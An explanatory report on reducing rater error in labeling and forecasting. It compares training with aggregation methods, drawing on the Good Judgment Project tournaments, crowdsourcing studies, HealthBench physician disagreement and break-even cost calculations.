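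Once a project has measured a constant bias, it can subtract it. In the example from the first section, a course that halved the bias of nine raters reduced their expected squared error from 52 to 25. Estimating the bias from 25 gold items and subtracting it would instead reduce the error to about 17. The correction works this well only if the bias is the same on every kind of item.

A shared error often affects only a few items, so a random set of gold items can miss it. If a misconception affects 2% of items, a random set of 50 gold items has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Törnberg warns that comparing AI labels with human ones on a small sample is unlikely to reveal dialect bias. Matched pairs are more efficient for testing a suspected error. They also reduce the need for an agreed answer key, because two texts that differ only in dialect should get the same toxicity label, whatever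 that label is. An ordinary gold item can't reveal a misconception that the expert who wrote its answer shares with the raters.

With enough gold items, a project can estimate the correlations and build them into the combining rule. Li and Hai did this with half of their items and tested the results on the rest. They used the estimates to choose how many judges must approve an item before the panel accepts it, given the losses from wrongly accepting or rejecting one. On their scale, a majority vote produced a loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold from each judge's error rates, assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and adding the correlations reduced it to 50.77.

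Most of the gain thus came from accounting for costs and individual error rates, and less than a fifth came from modelling the correlations. A model of correlated raters mainly corrects the project's estimate of how reliable a consensus is. When every judge on the panel makes the same mistake, the model cannot recover the right answer from their votes.

Comparing raters' reasons can find the right answer more often than counting their votes, if at least one rater has it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that has several language models write out solutions, finds the steps where they diverge, and has another model decide which branch has the better argument. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the method chose the right answer on 65% of problems in a school maths benchmark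 and 82% in a competition maths benchmark. Majority voting gets all such problems wrong by definition. Across all problems, the method beat voting by an average of about three percentage points. It may work unusually well in maths, because a third party can check a disputed step without knowing the final answer.

### Asking what other people will say

Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule that can overturn a mistaken majority without gold items. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than was predicted.

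The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say yes and expect 85% of the group to agree. The other 40 know about Harrisburg, but also know that many people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 79%, but only 60% actually say yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

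The rule comes from comparing two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it is not. Suppose 90% of people would say it is the capital in the first world and 60% would in the second. People who know these figures but not which world they live in will predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share will therefore be higher than predicted if Philadelphia is the capital and lower if it is not. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on people's votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly, because the same votes and confidence can occur when the right answer is yes and when it is no.

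They tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items where they also recorded confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The gain was largest on state capitals, at 48%. For the artworks, it lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from half to about a quarter, which offset the professionals' shared caution.

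The gain was just 14% in the general knowledge study, the only one to use online crowd workers. For 81% of its questions, respondents predicted on average that between 40% and 60% of people would say yes, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. Predictions so close to an even split give the rule little information. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon notes that if people have no idea what others think and guess an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's answer.

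The rule also needs a minority who know the right answer and realise that others don't. Someone who understands AAE and expects other raters to find a harmless tweet offensive would qualify, but if nobody on the panel recognises the dialect, there is no informed minority. Raters can also give dishonest predictions to help the answer they favour, although Prelec and colleagues describe a payment scheme that discourages this. Each item requires two responses instead of one, so the alternative on a fixed budget is a majority vote of more people.

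### Whether training removes a shared error or adds one

Training can remove a misconception that every rater has, which no rule for combining their existing answers can do. But everyone who takes a course hears the same lesson, so the course may also make raters' remaining mistakes more alike. If a course halved the variance of each rater's errors from 144 to 72 while raising the correlation between raters' errors from 0.1 to 0.5, each rater would improve, but the error variance of a nine-rater average would rise from 28.8 to 40.

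The priming experiment is the clearest sign that instruction can reduce a bias raters share, and it worked because it addressed a specific cause. General instructions have done less. Sap and colleagues note in their follow-up that several hate-speech datasets gave raters detailed definitions of toxicity, yet researchers still found bias against AAE in some of them. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, also warns that priming sometimes encourages raters' implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

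Experiments with AI raters suggest how trying to correct a bias can create a new shared error. All 19 models Törnberg tested rated people with typically Black or Arab names as more employable than people with typically white names when their biographies were otherwise identical. When the cue was dialect instead of a name, the bias reversed in all 19. Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models against the best-known form of hiring discrimination, overcorrected, and did not address the less visible form. The study did not observe the models' training, so this is a guess, though it would explain why the two biases point in opposite directions.

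In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models predict how survey respondents had voted in three US presidential elections. The predictions were right for about 85% of individuals, but for some demographic groups the predicted vote share was wrong by ten points or more. Asking each model several times and taking the majority answer did not reduce these errors, and instructing the models to be fair doubled the error for one group. Removing gender from the voter profiles cut the largest error for a gender group by 22% to 42%, but removing race raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40%.

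A written rule can fix one error that human raters share and create another. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) presents criteria under which a tweet is toxic only if it is aggressive and explicitly aimed at someone else. Two linguistics students who trained with the criteria agreed on 92.5% of 400 tweets, compared with 76.5% for two students who worked without them. The criteria keep casual swearing and much ordinary AAE from being labeled toxic. But they also treat ironic remarks that only hint at a target as not aimed at anyone, so raters who follow them will all pass a sarcastic insult that never names its victim. Higher agreement doesn't show whether the rule is right about such tweets. Testing that would require gold items that include both veiled insults and harmless tweets in AAE.

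## Training and aggregation in the same forecasting tournaments

The US intelligence forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015 offers some of the best evidence on whether training still helps once a project pools its forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. Its researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, and to working alone or together, then tried many ways of combining their forecasts.

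### The experiment

The questions covered events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. They stayed open for 102 days on average. Forecasters could change their answers at any time, and their Brier scores were averages over all the days a question was open.

Mellers and colleagues report on the first two years. The first began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and warned them about errors such as overconfidence. Some took a course in imagining different scenarios, and the rest had no training. Within each group, some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. Others traded in a prediction market, where a contract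 pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

In the second year, the researchers kept the probability course and put the 60 best performers of the first year, about the top 2%, in five teams of 12. They called these people superforecasters and, because they selected them by performance, this group was not random.

The table shows average Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale for questions that were open for at least a month. "Trained" refers to forecasters who were given the probability course.

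| | Year 1, first week | Year 1, middle two weeks | Year 1, last week | Year 2, first week | Year 2, middle two weeks | Year 2, last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Saw others' forecasts, untrained | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| Saw others' forecasts, trained | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 | – | – | – |
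| Team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered the scores of people working alone by 6% to 10%. Teamwork made a bigger difference, especially near the end of a question, when members had news to share. In the last week of second-year questions, untrained teams scored 0.16 and untrained individuals scored 0.26. Part of that advantage may come from teaching, since every team had lessons in giving useful criticism and explaining forecasts.

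In the second year, training helped teams less than it helped individuals. Trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week, better in the middle and the same at the end. Mellers and colleagues found that untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else, which would make sense if training and teamwork partly correct the same errors.

Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so some of the differences in the table could reflect how hard their questions were. The researchers also compared forecasters' scores on the same questions, and the benefits of training and teamwork remained.

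The elite teams' results are harder to interpret because the experiment cannot separate the possible causes. Their members were talented, but they also had talented teammates, a flattering title and an unusual willingness to work, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The experiment does show that their first-year results were not mostly luck, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and these did not.

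### How long the training lasted

Over the four years, trained individuals beat untrained ones by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. The project's researchers found the advantage at both the beginning and the end of each season, which lasted about nine months, longer than most follow-ups in debiasing experiments. But forecasters could reopen the course whenever they liked, and the researchers revised it every year, so the results do not show how long the effect of a single session would last.

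To find out which lessons mattered, the researchers asked trained forecasters in the fourth year to tick the principles they had used to justify each forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar past events were more accurate than others. By then the course also covered political analysis, such as the motives of leaders and the role of international institutions, but using this material had no clear association with accuracy. The evidence is only suggestive because people chose which principles to apply, but it supports keeping a course short.

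### Which errors the interventions removed

Satopää and colleagues used their BIN model (for bias, information and noise) to find out which errors each intervention removed. In the model, all the evidence bearing on an event adds up to a total, Z\*, and the event happens if Z\* is positive. A forecaster works from a personal total, Z, which includes some of the real evidence and some irrelevant material. Bias, information and noise have the same definitions as in the coin example, but with Z in place of the forecast and Z\* in place of the outcome.

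The forecaster turns Z into a probability without realising that it contains bias or noise. The model uses these totals rather than probabilities because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. On the probability scale, a strong bias towards 1 leaves little room for noise, so the two errors are hard to tell apart.

It is hard to divide an improvement among its causes because the value of removing one error depends on which others remain. Suppose a forecaster has no information and says 0 or 1 at random about events that happen half the time. Their expected Brier score, on the 0 to 1 scale, is 0.5. If they gain perfect information but the overwhelming noise remains, the score stays at 0.5. Removing the noise then lowers it to 0, so the whole improvement is attributed to noise reduction. If the noise is removed first, the forecast becomes a constant 0.5, which scores 0.25, and adding perfect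 information removes the other 0.25. Satopää and colleagues average over every possible order, which here attributes 0.375 of the improvement to removing noise and 0.125 to adding information.

They applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled, using 87 to 191 yes-or-no questions for each comparison. They reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Bias therefore means expecting too much or too little change. The scores below are on the 0 to 1 scale.

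| Comparison | Measured Brier score | Cut through bias | Cut through information | Cut through noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams: untrained and trained | 0.18 and 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained: individuals and teams | 0.22 and 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained: individuals and teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
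| Trained teams and elite teams | 0.14 and 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and elite teams | 0.19 and 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Nearly all of the course's benefit to individuals came from reducing noise, although it was designed to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the course taught people to use numbers more consistently. Someone who understands that 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, while 0.90 means only 9 to 1, is less likely to switch between them arbitrarily. Starting from the frequency of similar events would also make people's forecasts less noisy.

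Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. In the model, the probability that teams were less biased than individuals is at least 99%. The probability that trained forecasters were less biased than untrained ones is 86% among individuals and 77% among teams. The size of the elite teams' 15% reduction is very uncertain, because the probability that they were less biased than untrained individuals at all is 90%.

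Another reason for caution is that the noise term could include systematic errors that the model fails to describe, as Satopää and colleagues acknowledge. They found the model fairly robust in tests on simulated data but could not rule this out. The percentages also refer to the model's expected error, which is higher than the measured error. For untrained individuals in the last row, the published estimates imply a Brier score of about 0.25, while the actual score was 0.19.

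In roughly the last ten days before a question was settled, elite forecasters became more biased than ordinary teams because they put too many probabilities at or near zero. Satopää and colleagues think these forecasters were competing for first place. Rounding a probability of 0.05 down to almost zero improves a forecaster's score slightly on most questions and hurts it badly on a few, which may be a good gamble for someone trying to finish first.

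### What different pooling rules do

If training mostly removes noise, averaging is a direct alternative, because it removes noise too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the same model to pooled forecasts from the tournament in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals, again 30 days ahead, improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise. It also worsened the score by 0.02 by pulling forecasts towards 0.5 and discarding information that only some people had. The net gain was about 0.05, several times the gain from training an individual.

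They compared this with other rules, including a regularized Bayesian aggregator, which uses the spread of forecasts to estimate how much disagreement comes from noise and how much from different evidence. It cannot separate the two exactly with one forecast per person, but only noise can explain very wide disagreement. In a large crowd, it usually extremizes the average. The table summarises how the rules changed the errors of people working alone.

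| Pooling rule | Noise | Bias | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of probabilities | Large reduction | Increase, mainly for distant events | Some loss |
| Median or trimmed mean | Large reduction | Little change | Some loss |
| Mean of probits | Large reduction | Little change | Little change |
| Bayesian aggregator | About half of its total gain | Reduction | Gain |
| Prediction market | Reduction | Reduction | Largest gain |

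The market result comes from only one year of data on two markets, but it fits the theory. Someone who knows something the others don't can profit by trading on it, while an average gives that person the same weight as everyone else.

Increasing the crowd from 5 untrained forecasters to 75 improved the averaged forecast only slightly and did not correct its pull towards 0.5. The Bayesian aggregator gained more from the extra forecasters. But when nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team, it did worse than a plain average of probits because it treated leftover noise as private knowledge. For elite forecasters, whose forecasts often needed little extremizing, no rule was significantly better than averaging at this horizon.

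### Weighting and extremizing in the tournament

In the first year, *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) compared three additions to a simple mean. The first gave more weight to people who scored high on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and numeracy. The second let each forecast's weight fade over a couple of days. The third extremized the average with an exponent between 3 and 4, which turns a probability of 0.70 into one between 0.93 and 0.97.

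Extremizing helped most and weighting by test scores helped least. Extremizing each person's forecast and then averaging did much worse than averaging first and then extremizing. The median, without any extremizing, came a close second to the extremized mean, which makes it an attractive choice for a project with no past data from which to choose an exponent.

Satopää and colleagues' analysis of pooling rules supports the same conclusion. They predicted each question with settings fitted to all the others, and tried every combination of time decay, weighting by past accuracy and effort, and recalibration. Recalibration, a more flexible form of extremizing that can also shift forecasts up or down, was about as accurate alone as any more complicated combination. It accounted for nearly all of the full method's reduction in bias and most of its gain in information, while weighting and time decay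 mainly reduced noise. For distant events, recalibration sometimes added noise, probably because it was fitted to accidental patterns in a limited set of questions.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, estimate what each part of the project contributed. They credit training with an advantage of about 10%, and teams or markets with another 10%. Better statistical methods added about 35% over an unweighted average. The best combination beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. By these estimates, statistics contributed more than training did, even without counting the gain from simple averaging.

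Whether markets or pooled forecasts were more accurate depended on how the forecasts were combined. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a two-season experiment with more than 2,400 people in which market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of forecasts. Ungar and colleagues also found that markets were more accurate than teams' unadjusted averages, but less accurate than the teams' forecasts once the researchers had weighted, updated and extremized them. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone, so the two methods may capture different information.

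### How much of the training gain survives pooling

The 10% advantage that Tetlock and colleagues give for training is close to the gain for individuals, and a project cannot assume that training will improve a pooled forecast by as much. The BIN estimates allow a rough calculation for a very large crowd. Suppose that averaging the crowd's probits removes all the noise but leaves bias and information unchanged. The last column below shows the resulting expected Brier score, calculated by setting noise to zero in Satopää and colleagues' formula. The two pairs of rows use slightly different sets of questions.

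| Forecasters | One person | Very large crowd, no noise left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.242 | 0.149 |
| Trained | 0.226 | 0.148 |
| Untrained, on the elite comparison's questions | 0.245 | 0.148 |
| Elite | 0.130 | 0.102 |

Training cuts one person's expected error by 0.016, or 7%, but cuts the crowd's by only 0.001, or less than 1%. More than nine tenths of the gain disappears in the crowd because averaging would have removed the same noise without training.

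That is the extreme case. The BIN model counts a random error as noise even if many people make it together, for example because they all believed the same false report, and averaging doesn't remove such shared errors. If everyone shared 30% of the noise variance, and training reduced the shared and personal parts equally, the large crowd would score 0.187 without training and 0.178 with it, a cut of 5%. The 30% is only an assumption, but it shows how much the answer depends on correlated errors. For an ordinary crowd, training would therefore plausibly cut the pooled error by between 1% and 5%, compared with 7% for one person.

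A small panel would keep more of the benefit of training, since averaging fewer forecasts leaves more noise for training to remove. Because a course can take only 45 minutes, even a 1% gain might justify it if the same forecasters will answer hundreds of questions. It is much harder to justify if raters leave after a week.

### A few elite forecasters or a large ordinary crowd

Pooling reduces the advantage of elite forecasters much less. In the table, their advantage is 47% for one person and still 31% for a very large crowd, because elite forecasters also have more information and probably less bias. One typical elite forecaster would score 0.130, better than the 0.148 of an unlimited crowd of untrained people whose forecasts were simply averaged. A better pooling rule could narrow or close that gap.

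*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared small crowds of elite forecasters with ordinary crowds about three times as large. The researchers used the tournament's first three seasons to identify the elite forecasters and the fourth to compare the crowds. The elite crowds were more accurate, both in prediction markets and in teams whose forecasts the researchers pooled statistically. Markets and pooled teams were roughly tied, so on these questions who took part mattered more than the method of combining their forecasts.

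Both sides of this comparison worked under similar arrangements, so it is better evidence for selection than the elite teams' raw scores. It doesn't isolate talent, since the elite forecasters had kept at the task for longer and probably tried harder. Although the paper is recent, its data come from the same 2011 to 2015 tournaments, so they don't show whether elite crowds would have the same advantage on today's questions, with AI tools available to everybody.

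Atanasov and colleagues also found that trading profits and Brier scores were equally good for identifying elite forecasters. The best market traders did as well as other elite forecasters when they later had to state probabilities. Among the rest, rankings by profit were less stable from season to season, probably because one large bet can decide a trader's result.

The popular claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30% comes from a study that had no pool made up only of superforecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the evidence, traces the figure to this study. The winner was the project's best pooling method, which selected and weighted forecasters from the wider group and extremized the result. The plain average of the forecasters did notably worse than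 the analysts' prediction market, and the forecasters' own market did about as well as the analysts'. The researchers picked the winning method after seeing the results, though they reported that several others came within 2% of it. The 30% figure therefore owes a great deal to aggregation and is weak evidence of how elite forecasters compare with experts.

### Why rating AI outputs is different

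All the successful methods in the tournament, apart from the simplest averages, depended on knowing the outcomes of past questions. The project used these outcomes to choose exponents, weight people by past accuracy and give them feedback. It needed a great many outcomes to identify its best forecasters, and it got them by having thousands of people answer hundreds of questions over several years. With only 20 questions, the top 2% would have included a lot of people who were just lucky.

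A preference between two chatbot replies usually can't be checked against a later outcome, as a forecast can. A project can instead score raters on gold items, whose answers an expert has written. But if some raters share a mistake with that expert, selecting the best performers will favour the raters who make it.

Forecasters could spend weeks on a question, search for news and revise their answers, and most were volunteers who enjoyed the work. A rater, by contrast, may have two minutes and all the relevant evidence on the screen. Raters will therefore often differ less in their private information, and such differences are much of the reason for extremizing. They may differ more in care, and if so, removing noise would help even more.

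Some judgements about AI can eventually be checked against an outcome, such as a rater's estimate of the probability that a program will pass a hidden set of tests or that a system will fail within a month of release. For these, a project can keep Brier scores, fit an exponent and look for the top 2% of its raters, much as the Good Judgment Project did with its forecasters.

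## Crowdsourced labels: better workers or more of them

Projects that hire crowd workers usually pay by the judgement, so they can compare the cost of training with the cost of extra raters. Extra raters looked cheap in 2008, when a label cost a fraction of a cent. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested the use of extra raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels, ten for each item in five language tasks.

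### How many workers match an expert

In the most detailed test, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had already scored the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how well one expert's scores correlated with the average of the other five, and how many workers' scores they had to average to match that correlation.

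| Scale | One expert | One worker | Ten workers | Workers needed to match an expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.418 | 0.689 | More than 10 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.201 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.530 | 0.844 | 5 |

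With all seven scales pooled, it took four workers to match an expert. That number depends as much on the experts as on the workers. For anger, two workers were enough, partly because the experts agreed so little with each other.

Averaging ten workers' scores was not enough to match an expert on fear, but averaging more probably would be. If workers' scores correlate at r with each other, the average of k workers should correlate with the experts √(k/(1 + (k − 1)r)) times as strongly as one worker does. The figures for one and ten workers imply that r is about 0.3 for fear, so about 15 workers would match an expert. On the other six scales, the same calculation gives either the number of workers that Snow and colleagues found necessary or one fewer.

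The other tasks had right answers. When ten workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, their majority matched the answer key on 89.7% of pairs, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such pairs. Workers were right 94% of the time about which of two events came first. When they identified what kind of president a text referred to, their majority differed from the key on only one of 177 examples, where the key wrongly listed the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

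Snow and colleagues also used some of the expert answers to estimate each worker's error rates, and weighted the votes accordingly. Averaged over panels of two to ten workers, this raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on the sentence-pair task and 3.4 points on the event-ordering task.

The researchers also trained a simple program to predict the headline scores. On five of the seven scales, it did better when trained on one worker's score per headline than on one expert's. They suggest that an expert's personal biases affect the whole dataset, whereas a crowd's dataset combines scores from several workers, whose biases partly cancel. Both versions of the program performed poorly, with average correlations below 0.2, so the result only hints that it is better to spread items across many people.

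### Another label or another item

If the labels are for training a classifier, each extra label can go either to an item that already has one or to a new item. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared these options on 12 public datasets, simulating workers by flipping correct yes-or-no labels at random.

When each label had a 60% chance of being right and the project already had 100 items, relabelling those items produced a better classifier than labelling new ones. When labels were 80% reliable and the project had only 50 items, labelling new items worked better. Relabelling helps most when labels are poor and the classifier has already been trained on a fair variety of items.

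Items can also cost money to obtain. If an item costs three times as much as a label, an item with five labels costs twice as much as an item with one, so the same budget buys half as many items. With workers who were right 60% of the time, five labels per item still produced better classifiers than one label on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

Choosing which items to relabel is better still. Sheng and colleagues chose them by combining two estimates: how uncertain the true label was, given the number of votes on each side, and how uncertain a classifier was about the item. With the same number of labels, this raised the classifiers' average accuracy from 73.7%, when labels were spread evenly across items, to 79.5%. The more obvious method, buying more labels wherever the existing ones are most mixed, wastes money on a few contentious items and never relabels an item that its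 first three workers all got wrong.

These simulated workers made independent mistakes, and all items were equally hard. Sheng and colleagues expected real workers to make correlated errors, and relabelling cannot correct a mistake that most workers share.

### Screening and training

In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (2015), Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert argue for improving the workers before they start. The researchers tested 34 combinations of task and method, with 40 workers judging 50 items in each, for a total of 68,000 judgements. The tasks were estimating the number of people in a photo, rating the sentiment of a tweet, finding the word that doesn't belong in a list, and rating a tweet's credibility.

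The main experiment used the first three tasks. Some workers faced no entry requirement, and some needed a good record on the site. Others had to answer four of five reading questions correctly, or study the rules and examples for their task and then label eight of ten items correctly, or do both. Half the groups could also earn a bonus for matching the majority.

On the harder tasks, accuracy was 55% to 80% for workers with no preparation and 65% to 90% for those with screening or training. The bonus added almost nothing once workers had passed a test. However, the methods affected agreement between workers more than accuracy. On the photos, the statistic for differences between groups was 346 for agreement with the most common answer and 47 for agreement with the true number.

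Mitra and colleagues conclude that methods aimed at the person, such as screening and training, work better than methods aimed at the process, such as paying workers for answers that turn out more common than other workers predict. Their second experiment does not support a claim that broad. All four of its groups had passed both the screening and the training, so it compared only what the researchers added afterwards, and the groups did not differ significantly in agreement with experts. The study also scored workers individually and left statistical aggregation to future research, so it does not show whether one trained worker is better than a vote of three untrained ones.

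Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, come closer to answering that. Their workers read sentences and marked whether each stated, for example, that a person was born or lived in a certain place. Developers use such labels to train programs that extract facts from news, but earlier teams had found crowd labels hardly helped. One team added 20,000 of them and raised its program's F1 score only from 0.20 to 0.22.

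The new method, gated instruction, began with a tutorial. Workers labelled practice sentences, saw at once what they got wrong and why, and had to correct every mistake before continuing. They then answered five gold items, and anyone who failed most of them had to leave. More gold items appeared during the real work, at growing intervals, and workers had to get at least 80% of the last ten right. Workers earned 50 cents for every 20 questions plus a dollar for finishing 200, so those who finished earned three cents per answer.

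The researchers compared the results with labels another team had bought for the same sentences. That team had used gold items to exclude poor workers and taken the majority of five answers. On a sample of 200, its labels had an F1 score of 0.58, compared with 0.77 for gated instruction. Half of the facts the earlier workers marked were wrong, compared with 23% with gated instruction.

The likely reason is that workers make the same error. The official rules count only what a sentence states directly, so if a sentence mentions that someone works in a city, marking that the person lives there is a mistake, though a natural one. A majority vote among five people won't correct it if they all make it, but a tutorial can correct it in a minute.

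Better labels also produced a better classifier. Trained on automatically generated data alone, it had an F1 score of 0.40. Adding the other team's 10,000 labels raised the score to 0.43, or to 0.47 when the same sentences were relabelled using gated instruction. With 20,000 gated labels on randomly chosen sentences, the score was 0.60. With workers this accurate, buying one label per sentence produced a better classifier than spending the same money on majority votes of three or more, much as Sheng and colleagues' simulation would predict.

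### Teaching or choosing

Neither study shows how much of the improvement came from learning, because workers in the training groups also had to pass a test. Selection alone can raise accuracy a lot, even if nobody learns anything. Suppose half the applicants are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 75%. If the project admits only people who get at least eight of ten gold items right, it admits 93% of the good workers and 17% of the poor ones, and average accuracy rises to 85%. This ten-point gain is about as large as the gains that Mitra and colleagues reported.

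To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign applicants to it at random and then measure everyone, including those who would have failed the test. The forecasting tournament assigned forecasters to its course at random, which is one reason its smaller gains are more credible as an effect of training.

If a project only needs good labels, it may not matter whether they come from selecting workers or teaching them, until the project has to grow. Selection loses 45% of the applicants in the example, and it fails if everyone has the same misconception, because then nobody passes. Teaching still works in that case, but it can't give workers an ability they lack.

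### When the experts disagree

Snow and colleagues could treat the experts as a standard because the tasks were simple. In specialist work, experts' labels are often noisy too. The largest recent body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing chatbots, in which physicians judged whether a reply met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two judges, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

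Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being more lenient than others. Differences in overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes both noise and real differences between good and bad replies, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case. They interpret all of it as noise that arises when a particular physician judges a particular case, which overstates the noise. The rate of disagreement between pairs of physicians implies that about 60 of the 82 points are disagreement and about 22 are differences on which physicians agree.

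By the same estimate, two physicians' verdicts on a case have a correlation of only about 0.38, while the average verdicts of two separate panels of five would have a correlation of about 0.75. Adding physicians would therefore help a great deal, whereas training everyone to be equally strict would barely help. The added physicians would be expensive, because they would have to be paid at physicians' rates.

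Changing the items may be easier than changing the physicians. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as in clear cases. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Still, these gaps explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so filling them would leave most of it in place. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that compared two groups of physicians, found that difficult cases were often plausible replies that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A written rule could settle whether implicit advice counts.

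Single experts this noisy make a poor standard. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts on HealthBench with those of individual physicians, and the model scored an F1 of 0.698. Physicians compared with their colleagues in the same way scored 0.672. The model could score higher without being a better doctor. Physicians each have their own quirks, so a grader that reliably gives the typical physician's answer will agree with them more often than they agree with each other, even if that answer is wrong.

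Discussion can produce a better answer key. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians judged 911 items and had an F1 score of 0.756 against each other. They scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final, adjudicated answers. Some of that increase is automatic, because an adjudicated answer will usually match at least one of the original two.

### The break-even volume

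Halving raters' noise is worth four times as many raters, but whether a course is the better buy depends on how many items the project will label. If training has a fixed cost F, and a project needs kᵤ untrained labels per item at price cᵤ or kₜ trained labels at price cₜ for the same accuracy, training pays for itself after

F / (cᵤkᵤ − cₜkₜ) items

This example uses the raters from the first section, who score 6 points too high with independent noise of 12 points. It assumes that a label costs 10 cents with or without training, and that a course costs $3,000, including the raters' time. One version of the course halves the noise and another halves the bias. The table shows how many labels per item each option needs to reach a given expected squared error, and how many items must be labeled before each course pays for itself.

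| Target squared error | Labels, untrained | Labels, noise halved | Break-even items | Labels, bias halved | Break-even items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 9 | 3 | 5,000 | 4 | 6,000 |
| 45 | 16 | 4 | 2,500 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 40 | 36 | 9 | 1,112 | 5 | 968 |
| 38 | 72 | 18 | 556 | 5 | 448 |
| 30 | Impossible | Impossible | – | 7 | – |

A project that can accept an error of 52 and has 2,000 items should skip the course and buy nine labels per item, for $1,800. With 20,000 items, nine untrained labels per item would cost $18,000, while the course that halves noise, plus three labels per item, would cost $9,000. As the target approaches 36, the limit set by the shared bias, small improvements from adding untrained labels become very expensive. No number of untrained labels can get below that limit, so there is no break-even point, and the project has to decide whether the accuracy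 is worth $3,000 plus the price of the labels.

The price of a label matters just as much. At the average price Snow and colleagues paid, about an eighth of a cent, the course would need about 210,000 items to pay for itself at a target of 45, so they had little reason to consider training. With physicians paid $5 a judgement, it would need 50 items. Trained raters may also want more pay or work more slowly. If their labels cost four times as much, the course that halves noise saves nothing on labels at this target, however large the project.

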